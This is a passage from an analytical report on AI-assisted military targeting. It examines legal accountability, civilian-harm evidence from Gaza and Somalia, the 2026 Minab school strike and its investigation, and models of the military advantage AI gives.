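US officials consider existing law sufficient. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". Pouw and Pijpers give this position some support. They describe the law of war as deliberately neutral about technology and trace many of its difficulties to words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which were ambiguous long before AI.

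The official is right that using software does not relieve a commander of her duties. But making her responsible does not give her the time or information to carry them out, and a commander with 14 seconds per target cannot properly assess each one. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers how decision-support systems let armies find and attack more lawful targets, and do so faster. Because the law judges proportionality attack by attack, a thousand lawful strikes could together do harm that no one weighed as a whole.

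### Is there a responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap exists if a system contributes to serious harm and nobody can fairly be held accountable for it. Suppose software marks a building as a command post because officers' phones gather there, but the building is a clinic that treats wounded officers. An operator approves the strike after 90 seconds, a commander signs the order, and 30 patients die. The vendor had recently changed how the software weighs phone data.

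The operator could face discipline for skipping a required check, or prosecution for deliberately attacking a building she knew was a clinic. If she followed the procedure and made an honest mistake, a war-crimes conviction is unlikely, because such crimes generally require intent or knowledge. She may still get the blame. Bode applies the term "moral crumple zone" to people who remain responsible for decisions they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

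The commander's liability is clearest if she knew the software was unreliable and used it without further checks. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she can also be liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But software cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not make her liable for the software's errors. If she reasonably relied on tested software, she may have broken no law. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault could lie with senior officers who set procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

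In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because international law attributes soldiers' acts to their state. Victims do not have to prove which officer or line of code caused a strike, but they must show that it was unlawful, and a strike based on a reasonable mistake may be lawful. They must also find a court that can hear the case, and governments are usually immune in foreign courts.

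Suing the vendor is difficult too, as the Vincennes case shows. Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. US law bars suits against the government over combat activities in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the companies. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

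The Vincennes case predates modern AI, so much of the accountability gap is not new. The law of war has long allowed some civilian deaths to go unpunished, and AI makes it harder to show that a particular death should be punished. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a model produced its recommendation, or which version was running. More people also share responsibility, including those who chose the data, set the threshold and approved the update, and each may have acted reasonably.

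Armies could make it clearer who is responsible by keeping detailed logs and naming an officer who answers for each database, threshold and update. States could also compensate victims without finding an individual to blame. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime.

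For strategic decisions, accountability is mainly political. A president who escalates a war on a model's advice may break no rule about individual attacks, even if the advice was poor and he never questioned it. If a war based on AI advice fails, Lushenko expects the political and military leaders who adopted the advice to be blamed, with consequences from censure to removal from office. Voters and legislators can impose those penalties only if they learn what the model recommended and how the president checked it, and governments can keep both secret.

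## Does AI-assisted targeting spare civilians or endanger them?

AI can make each strike less likely to kill civilians but still increase total civilian deaths in a war, because armed forces may use it to carry out more strikes. Researchers have described many ways for software to protect civilians, but no armed force appears to have published data showing that AI reduced civilian deaths in combat. The best-known evidence of harm comes from Gaza and Somalia, and most of it was reported by journalists who relied on anonymous officers or local reports of strikes.

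### What determines the number of deaths

The number of civilians a bombing campaign kills directly, D, depends on five quantities:

D = n · t · [e · w + (1 − e) · c]

Here n is the number of strikes per day and t is the length of the campaign in days. A share e of strikes hit the wrong target, and each of these kills w civilians on average. A strike on the right target kills c civilians on average, including deaths the commander accepted in advance and deaths nobody foresaw. AI can raise or lower each quantity.

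| Quantity | How AI could lower it | How AI could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes per day | Planners concentrate on the targets that matter most | Software refills the target list as fast as aircraft can attack it |
| Share on the wrong target | Cross-checks catch mistaken or outdated records | One program's error becomes the next program's input |
| Deaths per strike | Warnings about people nearby lead to a delay or a smaller weapon | Tracking software finds people at home with their families |
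| Length of the campaign | The enemy loses its forces sooner | Leaders can keep bombing because they never run out of targets |

Errors can build up because a targeting system is usually a chain of programs. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that each program passes its own flaws on to the next. If three programs are each right 95 per cent of the time, and a mistake by any of them spoils the result, the chain is right only about 86 per cent of the time.

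Reducing targeting errors does not protect civilians who die in strikes on the intended target. Suppose 10 of 100 strikes hit the wrong target and kill five civilians each, while the other 90 kill one each. Of the 140 deaths, 90 come from strikes on the intended target. If software eliminated the errors and all 100 strikes killed one civilian each, 100 civilians would still die.

The formula also leaves out people who die later because a strike cut off their water, electricity or medical care. A strike on an empty power station adds nothing to D, even if hospital patients die the following week for lack of electricity. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (2025), in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, urge armed forces to record these indirect effects as well as immediate casualties.

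### More strikes with fewer errors

Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a day and 10 of them hit the wrong target. New software cuts the error rate from 10 to 4 per cent and lets the air force carry out 1,000 strikes a day. Each strike is less likely to hit the wrong target, but the number of wrong strikes rises to 40 a day. To keep it at 10, the air force would have to limit itself to 250 strikes a day.

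Advocates of faster targeting can argue that it may end the war sooner. If destroying 10,000 targets would end the war, the slower air force needs 100 days and makes 1,000 wrong strikes, while the faster one needs 10 days and makes 400. This comparison assumes a fixed list of targets. If planners keep adding to the list, the faster air force reaches 1,000 wrong strikes after 25 days, so it makes fewer wrong strikes than the slower one only if the war ends before then.

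Israel's target list in Gaza apparently grew during the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that Israel had exhausted a list of Hamas targets compiled over years, then used AI tools to generate more and keep up the pace. In Iran, Trump was still weighing another round of bombing in December, months after the first campaign. Neither case settles whether faster targeting shortens wars, since nobody knows how long these wars would have lasted with slower targeting. Better evidence would include the target lists from before each war, the number of targets planners added later, and testimony from enemy leaders about why they stopped fighting.

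AI-assisted strikes may spare civilians by replacing cruder bombing. An army that can't find a rocket launcher may shell the whole neighbourhood, and software that finds it could save many lives. To test this, researchers would compare strikes with and without the software on similar targets, in similar places and under the same rules. They would also need to know which weapons the army used.

The United States may not have the records needed to compare civilian harm from strikes that used AI with harm from strikes that did not. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson claimed to have "no way of knowing" whether specific air strikes had used AI. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and The Independent had asked about a February 2024 strike. An official had publicly credited computer vision with helping to find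 threats around that time. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military later judged it "more likely than not" that the strike had killed two civilians.

To address the volume problem, Hudson suggests slowing a campaign after a set number of wrong strikes, whatever the error rate. This is a military version of the "error budget" that software engineers sometimes give a service. When failures exceed the budget, they stop releasing new versions until they understand the cause. The limit would work only if investigators found mistakes quickly, because a campaign of 1,000 strikes a day could exceed it long before anyone had finished the first inquiry.

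### How AI could protect civilians

The most detailed case for using AI to protect civilians starts from how they die. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 real incidents studied by CNA, an American research organisation. In about half of the cases in Afghanistan, troops had attacked civilians because they mistook them for the enemy. US commanders had assumed that the victims were usually bystanders near a genuine military target. Earlier measures to reduce harm failed because they rested on that assumption, and precise weapons do not protect people whom the attacker has misidentified.

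CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts incidents of civilian harm into 12 pathways. Several involve narrow tasks that suit software. For instance, drone operators often zoom in on a target just before firing and so miss a person walking towards it. A program could monitor the wider area and warn them. It could also detect when the car on the screen is no longer the one the operators started following, a mix-up that has led troops to attack civilian vehicles.

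Software could also warn operators when a building displays a red cross or red crescent, which they can miss when they use infrared cameras that don't show colours clearly. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, Australian forces have shown in field experiments that this is useful. A warning gives the operator a reason to check, although the symbol doesn't prove that the building is protected, since an enemy can misuse it.

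AI could also improve predictions of how many civilians a strike will kill. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that armies base these estimates on a snapshot and don't correct their models against the results of real strikes. If families have since taken shelter in a building, the estimate will be too low. A program could compare the original image with a new one and flag changes, such as extra vehicles outside. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could also model damage to infrastructure more accurately, taking account of local terrain and building materials.

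Palantir has built a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the US military's no-strike list, a worldwide record of protected civilian sites. Because that list can be out of date, users can add sources such as phone locations, recent photographs or reports from aid workers. Before the software runs, users also choose the search radius, the databases and the number of checks, and the protection depends on these choices. A 50-metre search, for example, will miss a school 60 metres away.

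American doctrine now gives AI a part in such checks. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance in April 2026 but did not release the new version. In it, the Pentagon expects AI to compare information from several platforms to test its accuracy, and adds material on reducing civilian harm. Targeting experts have also proposed an automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps. That idea has obvious appeal after the strike on the school in Minab. But in the same guidance the Pentagon also expects a faster tempo of operations, which could offset the benefit of better checks.

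RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argues that general-purpose language models could also help prevent civilian harm by filling the gaps in analysts' thinking that lead to it, provided the models supplement the analysts. For example, a model could search thousands of messages from residents and find the one that mentions families in a basement.

Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghan war, supports such tools partly because caution also has drawbacks. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in Syria in 2015, planners could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Faster and more accurate checks could shorten that wait. But Deptula doesn't expect armed forces to use the tools in a war with China, in which he foresees thousands or tens of thousands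 of targets a day. If he is right, these protective tools would go unused in the kind of war where the volume effect is greatest.

Sometimes the best way to protect civilians is to wait or use another weapon. Retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell recalled flying over an Afghan town in 2010 while fighters there fired on an American convoy. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings they were firing from, but he held back because the bombs would also have destroyed nearby homes. No vehicles were exploding, and a gunship arrived 15 minutes later and dealt with the attackers. Software might have counted the people in the houses, but Cantwell still had to judge whether the convoy could wait.

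The clearest measured benefit in this field came from changes to procedures. International forces in Afghanistan began recording civilian harm, and analysts looked for patterns in the records. Commanders then changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year. AI could speed up such analysis, but the improvement depended on commanders collecting the data and acting on it. Writing in 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed force choosing new capabilities for their value in protecting civilians.

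AI targeting should be compared with the actual human record, which includes deadly mistakes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification. Lewis and Ilachinski examined the Kabul strike and concluded that several of their proposed warnings might have averted it. Their conclusion is plausible, but nobody has tested the warnings in combat and counted the lives saved.

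### What reporters found about Gaza

Israel's campaign in Gaza is the most prominent case of AI-assisted targeting with heavy civilian losses. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, relied on anonymous intelligence officers who had used Israel's AI targeting systems. The Lavender system marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and facilities to bomb. According to The Conversation, it generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

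Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to the officers in *‘Lavender’*. They said the army relied on it almost completely during the first weeks of the war, although about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. Some of the people it marked, they said, had only a loose connection to militant groups or none. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. How many of them were killed is unknown, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

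Longreads (2024) quotes one source who described human staff as a "rubber stamp" and said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The check could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher with the same name as a militant.

Lowering the number of civilian deaths allowed per strike could have saved far more lives than eliminating identification errors. Nordot summarises the officers' claim that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level Hamas member, and as many as 100 in a strike on a commander. For 100 low-level targets, a 10 per cent error rate means 10 misidentified people, along with anyone who died beside them. A limit of 15 per strike allows up to 1,500 civilian deaths. Many strikes must have killed fewer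 people than the limit, but even an average of two would mean 200 deaths.

The choice of time and place also raised deaths per strike. A third system, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a marked person came home, often to his family. In Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, describes the same problem in American night raids, where a suspect is easier to find at home but his children are there too.

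The reporting also casts doubt on the argument that better targeting replaces cruder bombing. Fortune (2024) relays the claim that the army used unguided bombs against low-value targets. If so, AI named thousands of minor suspects, and the army then attacked them with less precise weapons because it considered them unimportant.

Israel's military disputes much of this. In a 2024 statement to the Guardian, it denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says that human analysts make the final decision on targets and that those decisions comply with the law of war. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an analyst can make the final decision in 20 seconds.

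Later reporting supports some of the claims. The Washington Post's investigation backs the account of AI keeping up the supply of targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the investigation also found that the army had raised its limit on civilian deaths from one to 15. The magazine says this limit was for senior Hamas operatives, whereas +972's sources described a similar limit for junior ones. In December 2024 the New York Times reported an order that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike, even when the target was an ordinary fighter, which matches +972's account of both the size of the limit and the rank of the targets.

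Lavender's reported error rate and typical review time come from anonymous sources, and no public audit has confirmed them. Reporters also can't tell how many deaths resulted from AI rather than from the higher limits on bystander deaths, which commanders could have applied to lists compiled by hand. The two factors probably reinforced each other, because the list contained tens of thousands of names and officers were allowed to kill 15 bystanders for each one.

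### Somalia before and after Maven

American strikes in Somalia began years before the United States introduced AI, which allows a before-and-after comparison. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years before Project Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 (the date given in Manson's book) with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the main figures, and the last row of the table is derived from them.

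| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but this could be due to chance because the numbers are small, with about 9 such strikes in the first period and at least 31 in the second.

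The main difficulty is that the US government loosened its rules for strikes in the same year. In March 2017 Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without AI.

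The comparison can't separate the effect of the looser rules from that of Maven, because the rules already applied during roughly the last eight months of the "before" period. Dividing the data into three periods would be more informative: before the rule change, between the rule change and Maven's arrival, and afterwards. If the toll per strike jumped in March and stayed level in December, the rules would be the more likely cause. That test might still be inconclusive, though, because there were so few strikes.

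Strike counts under later presidents also suggest that policy matters more than technology. Task & Purpose cites Airwars figures of 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term and 51 during Joe Biden's. Strikes fell even though the Pentagon had Maven throughout Biden's presidency. They rose again after Trump returned, to at least 207 by July 2026, according to a separate count in *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026).

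The data also have weaknesses. Airwars built its database from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal documents (The Intercept, 2020). According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The organisation collecting the data therefore changed during the "after" period, which may have affected how many incidents were found.

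Attribution of the strikes is uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' total for 2023 may include strikes by other countries' forces. The Maven comparison covers earlier years, but it also counts alleged strikes, so it may have the same problem. Official figures are no better a guide. According to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, an Arabic account of Guardian reporting, the US military acknowledges only six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170.

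The analysis shows no reduction in civilian harm after Maven arrived, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. Maven could have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would have caused. Shabibi claims that there is no evidence of a reduction, and Bot Mutiny notes The Intercept's own warning that firm conclusions are almost impossible while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply includes no supporting data.

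Individual cases can show what AI contributed more clearly than the totals do. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Manson's book. Shabibi identifies it as the vehicle carrying a farm worker named Barakat and two friends home from an olive press. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed the friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. By this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was inside.

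## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was on the target list because the main US intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published its findings, so the public account of the causes comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's investigation as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

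### How the school became a target

The school in Minab, a city close to the Strait of Hormuz, stood on land that a Revolutionary Guard naval unit had once occupied. Commercial satellite images show that, apparently by 2017, the school had been walled off from the rest of the compound and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly and had 403 pupils on two floors, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

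An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database used for targeting, so the site kept its military label. It is unclear whether the analyst's note identified a school or only described new construction.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images that old would date from about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared. The images may have been older than reported or too poor to show the changes, or the people examining them may have missed the signs, a problem that newer images would not solve.

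In late February, after talks with Iran collapsed, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on US Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing such lists from hours to minutes.

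The site then went through further reviews by people, who normally include imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Officials said confidence that the site was military remained high throughout.

The missiles struck on a Saturday, while classes were in session. According to Outlook India, children gathered around teachers who were trying to protect them after the first missile, and the second killed many more. The timing is uncertain, but a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* puts two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. A gap that long might have given someone time to look at the site again.

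### How many people died

The most detailed count, in a report by the Spanish news agency EFE carried by ABC Color, lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. A United Nations fact-finding mission found that two US strikes that day killed at least 178 civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown*. The other strike, in the town of Lamerd, killed 22 of them, which leaves at least 156 for Minab, consistent with the EFE count.

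Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, also gives a count of 156 from Minab's prosecutor and one of 157, including 123 children, from unnamed independent investigators. If the lower figures all draw on the prosecutor's list, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Early counts were often higher. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the toll at 175 or more. Iranian state media still put it at 168 in November, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

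| Date in 2026 | Source | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Turse | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| 13 March | Iranian officials, in Fox News | 168 to 180 | Most of the dead |
| 17 September | UN mission, by subtraction | 156 | About 120 |
| 17 September | Independent investigators, in Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| 22 November | Iranian state media, in Sputnik | 168 | 123 |
| 27 November | ABC Color | 156 | 120 pupils |

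Many reports described a girls' school, but ABC Color lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

### The causes officials described

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision. These included the outdated record and the rush to finalise targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished this rush from that of a force under attack. The United States chose when to begin the war and had planned these targets in advance, so its leaders could have allowed more time.

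The third was the loss of staff whose job was to protect civilians. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. In 2025, Hegseth polled top commanders about cutting the programme. They all wanted to keep it, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026), but he cut it. Staffing across several teams fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten to one.

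Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews included mapping the civilian surroundings and looking for ways to attack at lower risk. They were never mandatory but had become routine. Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. Even the full team of ten would have had about 100 targets each to review.

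Members of Congress have questioned whether the cuts were lawful (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). By August the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme.

The fourth failure directly involved Maven, which some Central Command staff relied on too heavily and expected to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Officials could not explain why staff expected this. Staff apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, whereas in most experiments on over-reliance, people accept a machine's wrong answer.

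Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. That suggests the missing check was feasible, although nobody has shown that it would have caught the error at Minab.

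The New Indian Express argues that people, not AI, made the decision, and that the available evidence does not show that software independently chose to attack a school. Several human reviews failed to correct the wrong classification. Crootof likewise blames the Pentagon rather than AI for preventable targeting mistakes.

This view is persuasive about who is responsible, since people kept the old record, set the deadline, cut the staff and decided how far to trust Maven. But it does not rule out AI as a cause, because software can change how carefully people check a target. Palantir also has a commercial interest in blaming the data, and Bloomberg's sources said there were limits on what they could share.

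### Would the strike have happened without AI?

The strike could have happened without AI, because the error was in the database before planners used Maven to prepare for this war. Someone compiling a target list by hand from the same records would also have found the site listed as a naval facility.

US forces made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said analysts had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, an explanation China rejected. The databases that should have revealed the mistake did not show that the embassy had moved there in 1996.

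AI may still have affected when the strike happened. Suppose that without Maven, Central Command could have prepared only 300 targets for the first day. The school would have been among them only if planners had ranked it high enough. Otherwise, they might have struck it a week later, when the classrooms would probably have been empty, since few schools stay open under bombing. A strike at that point would have hit the same building but killed far fewer children.

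AI may also have made the error harder to catch, because staff who knew that no program was checking how old a record was might have checked it themselves. Investigators could test this by comparing how often planners caught outdated records before and after they adopted Maven.

### Would a slower process or a better-linked database have stopped it?

A slower process would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to look at new evidence. The record had been wrong for about nine years, and a lawyer who spent an hour rereading it would have learned nothing. A recent photograph of the playground could have raised doubts within minutes. Checking a current image of each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 analysts. Some sites would need longer, but a basic check seems to have been possible even on the compressed schedule.

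A better-linked database would have been more likely to prevent the strike, because the 2019 note would have appeared beside the military label, but someone would still have had to act on the note. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated, according to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and its summary of CNN's reporting does not establish that the Minab record carried such a warning. If the record did carry one, commanders might have ignored the analyst's note as well.

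The database could instead have blocked strikes on any site with conflicting information until someone resolved the discrepancy. That rule would probably have stopped the strike if the note was clear enough to trigger it. It would also have delayed attacks on some genuine military sites. Commanders who wanted to paralyse Iran on the first day would have resisted that delay.

### What the UN mission concluded

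On 17 September, the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about the strike in Lamerd, although Central Command had said in March that its forces did not strike the town that day.

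The mission found that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It found no evidence that anyone was using it for military purposes. An Iranian-American journalist had told Fox News that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard navy personnel and that Iran used civilians as shields. But the children of military personnel are civilians, and their parents' jobs do not make a school a lawful target.

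The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. It found that US forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and were reckless rather than merely negligent, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*. The claim about ignored database warnings could support this finding, because officials who saw such warnings would have known of the risk. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court. War-crimes convictions also generally require intent or knowledge, so a court could accept much of the mission's account and still acquit an individual officer.

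Ynetnews also reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources instead described an old classification that nobody had corrected. Both could be true if the label made the site look like a base and the report of a commander made the strike urgent. But if planners were targeting a particular person, correcting the label might not have stopped them. They would still have had to verify that he was there and weigh his death against the deaths of the children in the building.

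The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings, according to Gulf News. The mission had written to Washington three times without receiving a reply, according to Shalev. Its report is not binding.

### The unpublished inquiry

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. The first two stages of a damage assessment confirmed US responsibility within a week, according to CNN reporting cited in Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). The Pentagon reportedly never authorised a third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would have examined the causes.

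That assessment was separate from the command investigation that Hegseth announced on 13 March, led by a general from outside Central Command. Hegseth said, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile, but the government did not formally accept responsibility. Trump said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

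Officials told Bloomberg that by September the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by not declaring the inquiry complete, and the committee might not publish the report.

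The Pentagon still had not released its conclusions by 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color reports. That week, relatives of the victims had their first hearing in a civil case in Tehran seeking compensation from Washington. Iran says it has also begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. The American case will face the same legal protection for wartime combat that blocked the claims of the Flight 655 victims' families.

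Congress may have a better chance of obtaining the evidence. Democrats won both houses in November, which gives them the power to open investigations, according to The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, has promised "vigorous oversight" of the department.

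## How large a military advantage does AI give, and how long does it last?

AI gives the largest military advantage to states that already have good sensors, plenty of weapons and people who can act on the software's output. A lead in AI models alone gives a smaller advantage and probably lasts only months, though a rival's armed forces may need much longer to put similar models to use. Nobody has measured the overall advantage in a war between two equally advanced states, so estimates rest on mathematical models, the history of older technologies and partial evidence from recent wars.

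### From software to military power

In the days before the strike on Minab, Maven helped planners prepare more than 1,000 targets. This speed is one of five main ways AI can increase military power, and each also requires something that software cannot supply.

| Route | What AI adds | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | Less time between finding a target and striking it | Weapons within range and commanders with authority to use them |
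| Better use of intelligence | Analysts can search far more images, signals and messages | Sensors, and records that somebody keeps up to date |
| More and cheaper uncrewed weapons | Aircraft and boats that need no crew | Factories, parts and a way to operate under jamming |
| Better planning | Staff can compare more plans and revise them sooner | Accurate supply data and transport to carry out the plan |
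| Cyber operations | Programs find software flaws faster | Access to enemy networks and engineers to repair one's own |

The scarcest resource limits the gain from AI. If an air force can prepare 100 targets a day and has the aircraft and munitions for 300 strikes a day, software that prepares 1,000 targets a day only triples the number of strikes. If munitions later allow only 100 strikes a day, the software no longer increases the number of strikes, although it may still improve the choice of targets. The American shortage of air-to-air missiles in the Iran war was a limit of this kind.

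Data can also be the scarce resource. Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue in *From Data to Victory* that armed forces should compete to collect and process data, build models from it and put those models into military systems, rather than race to deploy AI. A state that buys the best available model but has few satellites would still see little of what its enemy is doing.

### What better weapons are worth against larger numbers

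A formula from the First World War, Lanchester's square law, gives a rough way to compare better weapons with more weapons. It defines a force's strength as

strength = effectiveness × number²

Here effectiveness is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. A force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its number of units, because each extra unit adds firepower and also gives the enemy another target. If AI doubles the effectiveness of 1,000 units, their strength rises to 2 × 1,000², or 2 million. An enemy without AI needs about 1,414 units to match that, because 1,414² is about 2 million. If the enemy had only 1,000 units, the force with AI would destroy them all and have about 707 left.

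Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, used the law to argue for large numbers of cheap drones. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their example, in which 300 excellent autonomous jets with a nine-to-one advantage fight 950 simpler drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win and about 300 of them survive.

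According to ScienceBlog, the cheaper swarm wins "every time", but that is because the formula has no element of chance. A small change in the assumptions also reverses the result. If the jets had an eleven-to-one advantage, their strength would be 990,000 and they would win.

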